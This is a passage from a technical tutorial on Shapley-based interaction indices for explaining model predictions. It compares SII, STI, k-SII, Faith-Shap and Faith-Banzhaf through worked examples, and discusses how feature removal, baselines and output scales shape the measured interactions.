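Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the SII scores for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones until the total is right. They call the results n-Shapley values, but k-SII is a less confusing name when n already stands for the number of features. The calculation begins with the Shapley values at order 1 and raises the order one step at a time:

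k-SII(S) = SII(S) if |S| = k

k-SII(S) = (k−1)-SII(S) + B(k − |S|) · Σ SII(S ∪ K) if |S| < k

The sum runs over every set K of k − |S| features outside S. The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin with B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and B(4) = −1/30. They are used only because they keep the total equal to the output at every order.

At order 2, we subtract half of each pair's score from each of its two words. "Never" starts with a Shapley value of 1, and its pairs score 5.5 and −0.5, so its new score is 1 − 2.75 + 0.25 = −1.5. "Fails" falls from 0.5 to −2.5, and "impress" stays at 1.5 because the scores of its two pairs cancel out. The six scores now sum to 3.

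At order 3, the triple gets its own score of 3. We subtract half of it from each pair, which reduces "never fails" to 4, and add a sixth of it to each word, which raises "never" to −1. The resulting scores are the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII always equals these coefficients when k is the number of features. They also prove that raising the order doesn't change the scores if the model has no interactions larger than the current order. Comparing successive orders can therefore show how large a model's interactions are.

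Dhamdhere and colleagues had considered the order-2 correction earlier and disliked the results. Their example is a model that adds 1 for each of three features and another c if all three are present. STI gives each feature a score of 1 and each pair c/3. The correction gives each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3, but its definition gives 1 − c/6). If c is 12, each feature scores −1, although adding a feature always raises the output. The negative score compensates for high pair scores, but it seems a serious fault if we read a single score as the effect of the feature alone.

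### Faith-Shap: a constrained polynomial fit

Tsai and colleagues take a different approach and start from the regression that produces Shapley values. Instead of one number per feature, they fit one for every group up to order k, so the prediction for a mask S is

g(S) = E(∅) + the sum of E(T) over every group T inside S with 1 to k features.

The scores E minimize the weighted squared error, Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − g(S))², over all masks. For Faith-Shap, a mask that keeps some but not all of the features has the weight

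μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

and the empty and full masks have infinite weight. These are the weights that produce the Shapley values when k = 1.

We can compute the film review's six scores by hand. The infinite weight on the empty mask sets the constant E(∅) to 0, and the infinite weight on the full mask makes the scores sum to 3. The other six masks have equal weight.

The Möbius coefficients of the words and pairs would fit those six masks exactly, but they sum to 0. We have to add a total of 3 to them while keeping the squared error on the six masks as small as possible. The words are interchangeable, so we add the same amount s to each word and the same amount p to each pair, with 3s + 3p = 3. The prediction for a single word is then wrong by s, and the prediction for two words is wrong by 2s + p, which equals 1 + s. The sum s² + (1 + s)² is smallest when s = −0.5,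 so p = 1.5.

The scores are −1.5 for "never", −2.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress". The scores for the pairs are 5.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The prediction is exact for the empty and full masks and wrong by 0.5 for the other six, which gives a total squared error of 1.5. STI corresponds to s = 0 and p = 1. Its prediction is exact for single words but wrong by 1 for every mask with two words, which gives a total squared error of 3.

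For any number of features, the solution is

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] · C(k, |S|) · Σ [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] · m(T)

where the sum runs over every T that contains S and has more than k features. Each group keeps its own Möbius coefficient and takes on a positive or negative part of the coefficients that are too large to have their own scores.

Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices that solve a regression of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and interaction efficiency. All such regressions satisfy linearity. They satisfy symmetry only if the weight of a mask depends on its size alone, and efficiency only if the empty and full masks have infinite weight. The dummy axiom then fixes the remaining weights. It restricts them because the regression leaves out the larger groups. If the weighting made a useless feature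 tend to appear with members of those groups, the feature could pick up some of the groups' effect.

The theorem avoids the recursive and interaction distribution axioms by considering only regression solutions. Someone who wants a single score to describe a feature alone has no reason to accept that restriction.

### Faith-Banzhaf: the same fit with equal weights

If we give all 2^n masks the same weight, the regression produces Faith-Banzhaf. Nothing forces the prediction to be exact for the empty or full mask, so the constant is free to differ from v(∅). The solution is

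E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · Σ (1/2)^(|T| − |S|) · C(|T| − |S| − 1, k − |S|) · m(T)

with the same sum over larger groups as before. In the film review, the constant is 0.375, the words score −1.75, −2.75 and 1.25, and the pairs again score 5.5, −0.5 and 0.5. This is the fit with pairs whose R² was 0.95.

Many regressions with finite weights satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. Tsai and colleagues show that, with at least three features, only equal weights also satisfy a version of 2-efficiency for groups. Under this condition, if we merge "never" and "fails", the merged unit's interaction with "impress" must equal the sum of the two words' original interactions with "impress". The condition holds here because the merged unit's interaction is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 and the original scores, −0.5 and 0.5, also sum to 0.

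The fit that Faith-Banzhaf uses is older than the name. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) notes that BII can also be derived by finding the polynomial of a given order that is closest to v, a problem Hammer and Holzman studied. The BII score of a single word is its coefficient in the best additive fit, while the score of a pair is its coefficient in the best fit with pairs. BII thus combines coefficients from different fits, while Faith-Banzhaf takes them all from one fit.

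*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses Faith-Banzhaf at order 2 to explain CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image. The features are the words of the caption and the patches of the image, about 60 to 72 in total. In shapiq, a software library for these calculations, Faith-Banzhaf is called FBII, Faith-Shap is FSII and STI is STII.

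### Where the scores differ

| Index | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| BII | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 7.75 |
| STI | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| k-SII | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
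| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.75 | −2.75 | 1.25 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The sums exclude Faith-Banzhaf's constant of 0.375. Under SII and BII, "never" and "fails" keep the positive scores they have in an additive explanation. The other four indices assign the words' joint effect to the pair and give each word a negative score.

k-SII and Faith-Shap coincide here only because there are three features, and they can differ once there are four. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that STI, k-SII and Faith-Shap all agree if the model has no interactions above the maximum order, given a suitable way of filling in missing features. Each score is then simply the Möbius coefficient. The choice among them matters only when the model has larger interactions that an explanation leaves out.

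At order 2, the pair scores of all six indices are weighted averages of the same discrete derivatives. The weights depend on how many other features the context keeps. For a pair in a text with 12 features, the total weight on contexts of three sizes is:

| Index | No other features | Five others | All ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| BII and Faith-Banzhaf | 0.1% | 24.6% | 0.1% |
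| STI | 16.7% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Faith-Shap | 3.8% | 12.6% | 3.8% |

BII and Faith-Banzhaf put most of their weight on texts with about half their words missing, and this concentration increases with text length. In a 100-word text, more than 95% of the weight falls on contexts that keep between 39 and 59 of the other 98 words. STI gives the most weight to nearly empty texts. None of the six indices concentrates on small changes to the full text, which is the input we want to explain. The older chaining interaction index, which Fujimoto and colleagues include in their family, uses STI's weights in reverse and would give "never fails" a score of 6.

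Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game in which 11 people can work on a task. One person alone earns nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the group's earnings and each pair subtracts 0.2, because the two may not cooperate. Five people therefore earn 5 − 2 = 3, and all 11 earn 11 − 11 = 0. They argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about −0.2. The table below shows the scores at order 2, and its k-SII row is calculated from the SII row.

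| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 0 | −0.1 |
| BII | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| STI | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.213 |

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give scores close to the expected numbers. STI gives every person and every pair a score of zero, although any group of two to ten people earns something. Its score for each person depends only on what that person earns alone, and the pair scores then sum to 0.

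The game favors the regression methods because it is a polynomial of order 2 except when there is only one worker. STI's zero also correctly describes that lone worker, but the equivalent in text is an isolated word, which we rarely want to explain.

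## Which properties an index can and cannot have together

Shapley's axioms allow only one way to score single features but infinitely many ways to score groups. Every interaction index therefore adds another requirement, and some of these requirements conflict. For example, the indices that fit a model best can give negative scores to features that never lower its output.

### Why the axioms no longer give one answer

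Shapley's uniqueness proof relies on games that are worth 1 if all t members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. If only single features have scores, every member gets the same score a, and efficiency requires ta = 1, so a must be 1/t. Sarpong and Commey note that later uniqueness proofs reuse this argument.

If pairs have scores too, symmetry gives every pair of members the same score b, and efficiency requires

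ta + [t(t − 1)/2] b = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. For each group size from 2 to n, we can pick any b and solve for a, so an index of order 2 involves n − 1 free choices.

Dividing the equation by t gives a = 1/t − (t − 1)b/2. Here 1/t is the Shapley value, and each member belongs to t − 1 pairs. A feature's own score is therefore its Shapley value minus half the sum of the pair scores that include it, and by linearity this holds in every game. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this property hierarchical efficiency and prove it for k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap. Once we choose the pair scores, the single scores are fixed. High pair scores lower the single scores, sometimes below zero.

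The efficient indices differ in their choice of b. STI sets a to zero for every group of two or more, k-SII takes its pair scores from SII, and Faith-Shap uses the b that gives the smallest squared error. The other three indices are not efficient.

All six indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. They differ on the properties below.

| Index | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Best fit to v | No negative score for a feature that never lowers v |
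|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | yes, for single scores only | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| BII | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| STI | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| k-SII | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Most of the table comes from Tsai and colleagues, who leave out k-SII. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII is linear and efficient. It also satisfies symmetry and dummy, because a group's k-SII score only adds up SII scores of groups that contain it. The last column follows from the formulas. Under SII, BII and STI, a single feature's score is an average of its effects in different contexts, so it cannot be negative if none of those effects is. The other three indices apply corrections that can make the score negative.

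### A game that needs all four features

Suppose a model outputs 1 if its prompt contains all four facts needed for an answer, and 0 otherwise. Only the group of all four facts has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, which is 1. If the maximum order is 2, that group gets no score of its own, so each index has to handle its effect in another way.

| Index | Each fact | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
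|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| BII | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| STI | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |

No fact helps by itself, but each helps on average because it completes the set in a quarter of the possible orders. Someone reading the SII scores would think that each fact helps by itself and that each pair adds a bonus. BII gives the same impression with smaller numbers, which shrink quickly in larger games. If the answer required 20 facts, each pair would score 1/19 under SII and about 0.000004 under BII, so a reader of the BII scores would conclude that the facts hardly interact.

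STI correctly shows that no fact has any effect alone. However, its pair scores suggest that any two facts produce a sixth of the answer and any three produce half.

Adding a fact never lowers the output, but the remaining indices make each fact look harmful unless others accompany it. A user might therefore delete a fact and lose the answer.

The negative scores make more sense when we use the scores to predict v. With s facts present, the prediction is a constant plus a·s + b·s(s − 1)/2, which is a parabola in s. The true output stays at 0 until the fourth fact is added. A parabola that stays close to 0 for that long and then rises to 1 has to dip below zero first.

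| Facts kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| STI | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.24 |
| k-SII | 0 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

So the −0.2 in Faith-Shap is a term in a formula, and we should not read it as the effect of a fact. No choice of a and b can show that the model needs all four facts. To show that, we have to raise the maximum order to 4, where STI, k-SII and Faith-Shap all give the full group a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0.

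### The dispute over STI

Tsai and colleagues consider recursion and interaction distribution less natural than Shapley's axioms. They argue that Shapley's axioms specify what the scores should be in certain games, while recursion only relates the scores of larger groups to those of smaller ones.

Tsai and colleagues use examples to show that interaction distribution assigns too much to the top-order interactions. In one, each of the 11 members of a family can manage a wind turbine. One member alone earns 3, two earn 1.8, three earn 3.2, and all eleven earn 17. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, but these amounts reproduce the paper's scores.) From the third member on, each one adds more than the one before, so Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction between members. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and the two Banzhaf indices give 0.09, but SII gives −0.12 and STI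 gives −0.29.

The scores are negative because STI gives more weight than the others do to the case where nobody else takes part. In that case, a pair's interaction is 1.8 − 3 − 3 = −4.2, since two members earn less together than one earns alone. But a family that used STI to decide whether a tenth member should join would draw the wrong conclusion.

The case for STI is that each score below the top order has a direct meaning. It is a plain Möbius coefficient, because Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the score for a group of a given size to capture interactions of that size only. These scores also stay the same if we raise the maximum order further. Under the other efficient indices they can change sign, as they do in the game with four facts:

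| Maximum order | STI: fact, pair | k-SII: fact, pair | Faith-Shap: fact, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, none | 0.25, none | 0.25, none |
| 2 | 0, 0.17 | −0.25, 0.33 | −0.2, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.17 | 0.05, −0.2 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If one researcher ran Faith-Shap at order 2 and another ran it at order 3, they could publish opposite claims about whether the facts reinforce each other without either making a calculation error.

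Baniecki and colleagues also give STI's pair scores a clearer meaning by asking how much one feature changes another's Shapley value. In the film review, the Shapley value of "never" is −1 if it is the only word kept, 1 if we add "fails", −2 if we add "impress" instead, and 1 if we add both. We can treat these four numbers as a game between "fails" and "impress" and calculate Shapley values again. "Fails" gets 2.5 and "impress" gets −0.5, so the Shapley value of "never" in the full sentence is −1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 1. These contributions are exactly half of STI's pair scores, 5 and −1. At order 2, STI therefore splits each feature's Shapley value into the feature's effect alone and the amount each other feature adds to that value.

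Tsai and colleagues are right that STI predicts poorly, since its R² is −0.24 in the game with four facts. Their claim that its axiom is unnatural is less convincing, because refusing to credit one word for an effect that requires two seems about as natural as the dummy axiom. The exception for the top order is awkward, because the top-order scores have to absorb whatever the lower orders leave over. Faith-Shap spreads that remainder over all the scores, which improves the total fit, but then we can't interpret any score without the others.

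### The impossible trinity

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, present a more general limit, which they call the "impossible trinity". An explanation method takes a model f and an input x and returns a simpler function g. The theorem concerns three properties:

- **Interpretability:** g belongs to some chosen set of simple functions, such as sums of single and pair effects.
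- **Consistency:** the method returns the same g for every x.
- **Efficiency:** g(x) = f(x) at the input x that the method explains.

Here the possible inputs are the 2^n masked versions of one text. Efficiency must hold for each version we choose to explain, so if we also want consistency, it is a stronger requirement than the standard efficiency axiom.

Shapley values show the conflict. For the full film review, "fails" scores 0.5 and "impress" scores 1.5. If we explain "fails to impress" on its own, "fails" scores −2.5 and "impress" still scores 1.5. Each explanation sums to the correct output, 3 for the review and −1 for the phrase, but the score for "fails" changes sign. Zhang and colleagues worry that a doctor could see an AI system's insulin dose explained by three test results, ask what would happen without one of them, and get an answer that contradicts the first explanation.

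No method can have all three properties for every model if some models lie outside the set of simple functions. To prove this theorem, suppose f is a model outside the set. A consistent method returns a single g for all inputs. If g is also efficient at every input, then g equals f everywhere, so f belongs to the set, which is a contradiction.

This proof uses nothing about Shapley values, masks or neural networks. It shows only that a simple function cannot equal one that is not simple, and it doesn't show how large the error must be. In the film review, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.21 and the best fit with pairs has 0.95, but the theorem only implies that neither fit can be perfect. If we count functions of all orders as interpretable, the conflict disappears.

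Zhang and colleagues also give a quantitative version of the theorem. Suppose we divide the masks into regions and use a different explanation in each. By the triangle inequality, the total error of these explanations plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation. This version is more useful than the original because the bound shrinks to zero as the model approaches a simple function, so the severity of the trade-off depends on how much the model relies on large interactions.

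As a fallback, they keep consistency and replace efficiency with truthfulness. They write the model as a sum of parity functions and choose a set of these, such as all those with up to three features, as the readable part. An explanation is truthful if it gets every coefficient in the readable part right, even if it leaves out the others. The truthful gap is the sum of the squared errors in the readable part's coefficients.

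For parity functions of up to k features, the truthful explanation is the Faith-Banzhaf polynomial. This is because sums of such functions and sums of AND terms of up to k features are the same set of functions, and the Faith-Banzhaf polynomial is the best fit in that set over all masks. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with Harmonica, an existing algorithm that applies LASSO to uniformly random masks. On film reviews split into sentences, they report a truthful gap of 0.17 for Harmonica at order 3, compared with 1.39 for SHAP, 7.0 for STI and 15.5 for Faith-Shap. Harmonica should have the smallest gap, since it minimizes nearly the same quantity. It is more surprising that Faith-Shap does worse than SHAP, which may be due to errors from estimating so many scores on a limited sample.

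A truthful explanation can still mislead. In the game with four facts, Faith-Banzhaf recovers every parity coefficient up to order 2 exactly, but rewriting the same polynomial in AND terms gives each fact a score of −1/4.

### When the indices must agree

A model that is itself simple causes none of these difficulties. A generalized additive model of order k is a sum of functions of any shape, each depending on at most k features. A model of order 1 might add a curve for age to a curve for income, and a model of order 2 could also include a surface for both together.

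In this case, k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap of order k all agree, as Bordt and von Luxburg proved, and their scores recover the model as such a sum. They agree because each index gives a group its own Möbius coefficient plus some multiple of the coefficients of groups larger than k, and here those larger groups' coefficients are zero. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the indices as differing essentially in how they distribute the larger groups' effects.

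We still have to show that they are zero. For each function in the sum, any group larger than k contains at least one feature that the function does not use. Keeping or removing that feature does not change the function's value, so the terms of the discrete derivative cancel in pairs. This step can fail if we fill in a missing feature with a guess based on the others, as happened with the two thermometers that always agree. The guarantee holds if the features are independent or if we draw the missing ones without regard to those we keep.

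Zhang and colleagues report a result that conflicts with this theorem. In their test on a polynomial with three features and one three-way term, STI of order 3 gives the wrong output for six of the eight masks. The test must contain an error, because STI's scores at order 3 with three features are the Möbius coefficients, which reproduce every value function exactly.

By the theorem, if k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap of order k disagree, the value function has effects above order k that the explanation does not show separately. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no such effects. On the film review at order 2, k-SII and Faith-Shap agree perfectly even though the triple has a coefficient of 3, and only STI gives different values. Disagreement can also come from estimation error. For one nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input from similar training examples, Bordt and von Luxburg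 found interactions of orders 4 and 5 that disappeared when they used 5,000 samples instead of 500 to estimate each value of v.

A model with large interactions can still be explainable. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison, nearest-neighbor classifiers relied heavily on high-order interactions and tended to be less accurate than additive models, but we can explain their predictions just by showing the similar examples they were based on.

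### Choosing an index

Faith-Banzhaf is the natural choice for predicting what the model would do under other masks, because it has the smallest average error over all masks. Faith-Shap is better if the explanation must also match the full output exactly. In both cases, we should use the scores together, report R², and avoid quoting a single score as the effect of a word.

STI's scores below the top order directly measure what a word or phrase contributes by itself. STI is the safest of the efficient indices for dividing an output into shares that people will read one at a time, since it never penalizes a feature that only helps. Its top-order scores need a warning that they include the effects of larger groups of features.

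SII and BII suit the narrower question of whether two features tend to reinforce or weaken each other across contexts. SII is preferable if large groups matter, because BII scores for such groups are close to zero. BII makes more sense if the division into features is arbitrary. Neither set of scores should be added up. k-SII is harder to recommend on its own, since Faith-Shap fits better and STI is easier to read. But it takes little computation once we have the SII scores, and it provides a second check on whether the order is high enough.

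The discrete derivative with every other feature present is more suitable than any of the six indices for finding out what happens after a small change to the full input. In the game with four facts, it gives each pair a score of 1, because removing either fact, or both, loses the whole answer.

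## How removing inputs and scoring outputs shape the result

All six indices assume a value function v. For a language model, we have to define v by choosing what counts as one feature, what the model receives in place of a removed feature, and which number to take from its output. Interaction scores describe the resulting function, so two studies that choose differently can find different interactions in the same model and sentence without either being wrong.

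### What the model receives instead

Most networks expect a complete input, so removing a word or patch usually means putting something else there. The common options are:

| Method | What the model receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The remaining words can form a new sentence |
| Mask or unknown-word token | A placeholder in each gap | The model may guess the missing word, or may rarely have seen so many gaps |
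| Padding token | A token that normally fills unused space | It rarely appears in the middle of a sentence |
| Average embedding | The mean of many words' or patches' internal vectors | The mean matches no real word or patch |
| Black, gray or blurred patch | An altered image | Black areas add new edges, and blur leaves some of the content |
| Attention masking | The full input, with the removed tokens hidden from the others | It requires access to the model's internals |
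| Resampling | Words or patches from other inputs | It takes many model calls, and the replacements may not fit |

If we delete "never" from the film review, the classifier's input becomes "Her acting fails to impress", an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. If we replace "never" with a placeholder, the input still shows that a word is missing, and the classifier's output may reflect a possible negation. Both are reasonable ways to remove the word, but they can give different values of v.

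Many masked inputs are also unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Researchers call this kind of systematic error missingness bias. Its size varies with the share of features removed.

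That variation can create interactions. If every blacked-out patch lowered the log-odds of "tumor" by the same amount, the bias would affect the scores of single patches but cancel out of the interactions. Suppose instead that one missing patch lowers the log-odds by 1 and two missing patches lower them by 4. Two patches of plain background, neither of which contains any evidence, then have an interaction of 0 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and look redundant.

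Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by training a small linear correction to the model's outputs, which takes much less computation than retraining the model. The method works best with a separate correction for each fraction of features removed. However, the scores then describe the corrected model, and using different corrections for one and two missing features can by itself change the measured interaction between them.

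Some models can omit inputs entirely. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so we can drop some of them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which transformers still classify images with missing patches correctly, while ResNet-50, an older type of network that needs filler pixels, does not. But built-in support for missing inputs does not always help. Sridhar and colleagues found that it increased the bias of XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, on two of their three datasets.

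In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare six removal methods on 100 yes-or-no questions about images. They remove the whole image with each method and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities and those it gives when it receives only the text. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, is 0.37 with attention masking, about 1.4 with a mask embedding or an average embedding, and between 2.7 and 3.3 with black, gray or blurred patches. The model's answer probabilities with a black image are therefore far from those with no image.

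They then use Shapley values to score how much each answer depends on the text rather than the image. Among the questions the model gets wrong, the average score is 0.18 with attention masking but −0.15 with black patches. The ranking of the questions hardly changes, with correlations of at least 0.947 between attention masking and each of the other removal methods. Comparing scores between inputs therefore seems safer than relying on the size or sign of a single score, at least for scores that combine many features.

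Pair scores may be more sensitive to the baseline than single-feature scores. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) approximates the value function of a model that classifies molecules, with atoms as the features. The estimated pair scores have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the exact ones (1 means the same direction) when missing atoms are set to their average or to zero, but only 0.72 when they are set to one. The scores for single atoms stay above 0.97 under all three baselines. This test does not compare the exact scores across baselines, but the baseline of ones makes v vary about thirty times as much as the average does, so it produces a very different game.

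### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, organize these choices with an older idea from statistics. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a model F as a sum of a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

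There are many ways to split a model like this. To pick one, we choose a probability distribution for the missing features. The part for a group S is the average output when only S is known, minus the parts for all smaller groups inside S. This is the same subtraction that defines the Möbius coefficient, so the two are equal for any given input. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three distributions:

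- **Baseline removal** sets the missing features to fixed values b, so v(S) = F(x_S, b).
- **Marginal removal** draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features we keep, and averages the outputs.
- **Conditional removal** draws them from cases that match the features we keep, so v(S) is the expected output given those features.

Suppose a lender's model outputs an applicant's income and ignores education. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and this applicant has a value of 1 for each. Under conditional removal, v is 0 if we know neither and 1 if we know the income, whether or not we also know the education. If we know only the education, v is our best guess of the income, which is 0.8. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, although the model never uses education.

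Here are the interactions for this model and two others, with income as x₁, education as x₂ and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The sum shows the same effect as the two thermometers that always agree, whose interaction was −2. If the two inputs have correlation ρ, their interaction is −ρ(x₁ + x₂), so it varies from one applicant to another.

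The product contains an interaction, but the three methods give it different sizes. When both features are missing, marginal removal draws them together from the data, and their average product is 0.8. When one is known, the other averages 0, and so does the product. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.8 = 1.8. Under conditional removal, the average product is 0.8 whether one feature is known or neither is, so the interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.2. If the features were independent, all three methods would give 1.

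As the first two rows show, only baseline and marginal removal can establish that a model combines its inputs non-additively. However, marginal removal may pair a very high income with very little education, a combination that may be absent from the model's training data.

Baseline removal needs only one model call per mask, but the result depends on the baseline b. For the product x₁x₂, the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which is 4 with a baseline of −1 and 0 if either feature already equals its baseline. Similarly, when the filler is black, a black patch in a scan gets no credit, even if the model relies on the patch being dark.

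The output with everything removed need not be neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a sentiment model that rates "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. With every word removed, the model returns 0.54. Efficient scores add up to the difference between these two numbers, 0.27, so they leave most of the positive rating unexplained.

In text, replacing removed words with a fixed placeholder is a form of baseline removal, and replacing them with random words from other texts is a form of marginal removal. Using a language model to fill each gap with words that fit the remaining text is close to conditional removal. Given "Her acting never fails to …", the language model would probably suggest "impress" or a similar word, so removing "impress" would have little effect.

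### The scale of the output

The number we read off the output can also create or hide an interaction. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −4 without any clues, and each of two clues adds 2. The same four outputs on three common scales are:

| Scale | No clues | Either clue | Both clues | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
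| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The clues look independent on the first scale, synergistic on the second and redundant on the third. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the same change in log-odds has less effect near either end. One clue raises the probability from 2% to 12%, and the other then raises it from 12% to 50%. If the log-odds began at 0 instead of −4, the interaction in probability would be −0.28, because the first clue would bring the probability too close to 1 for the second to raise it much.

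Log-odds are a sensible default for classifiers because the last layer of a typical network adds up evidence on that scale before converting it to probabilities. But no scale is neutral. For example, if a user acts only when the probability exceeds 40%, both clues are necessary for that decision. A claim about how the network combines evidence is more convincing if the interaction has the same sign on several scales.

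Some studies convert model outputs to probabilities for convenience. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) does so before measuring interactions between words, so that different examples can be compared. Its scores may therefore include some interaction that comes only from the conversion.

### Scoring generated text

A chatbot's answer is a string of words, so we need a rule that turns it into a number. The usual choice is the log-likelihood of the answer the model gave to the full prompt. If that answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, its score under a mask S is

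v(S) = Σ log p(yₜ | S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Because the answer is fixed, one pass through the model gives all these probabilities.

*RepoShapley* (2026) compares log-likelihood with two other scores for choosing which pieces of a codebase to show a model that completes code. Exact match is 1 if the generated code is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, while edit similarity measures how close the two are. Log-likelihood worked best, partly because it rises when a piece of code makes the target more likely, even if not certain.

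These scores can lead to opposite conclusions about interactions. Suppose a model answers a question about a tower with a city and a year. One sentence of the document raises the probability of the correct city from 0.1 to 0.9, and another does the same for the correct year. Neither sentence affects the other part of the answer.

| Score for the whole answer | Neither sentence | Either one | Both | Interaction |
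|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −4.61 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.31 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exact-match row looks the same as it would for a model that has to combine two facts by reasoning, but this model only copies two facts into one answer. Log-likelihood avoids the problem because the logarithm turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum. Log-odds do not avoid it, although they were additive for the two clues. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues suggest treating each token of a longer answer as a separate game, which would show that one sentence supports the city and the other supports the year.

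The log-likelihood of the original answer drops if the model gives the same answer in different words, and it does not show what the model would write instead. It measures support for the original answer whether or not that answer is correct. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Once "Marie" is in place, "Curie" is likely even without the sentence that names her, so that sentence's score comes mostly from "Marie".

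Scoring an answer's meaning instead of its exact words can introduce interactions that come from the scoring rule. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for an answer among the web pages used to produce it. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each page supports each point. The value of a set of pages for a point is the highest rating among them. If two pages have ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, their interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6. Taking the maximum can never give two pages a positive interaction, so this method cannot detect when an answer requires combining them. That may be acceptable for deciding how to pay publishers, but it makes the method unsuitable for studying how a model reasons.

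### When the answer is random

Another approach is to let the model write a new answer under each mask and score that answer. Naudot and colleagues measure how similar each new answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is to the original answer's embedding.

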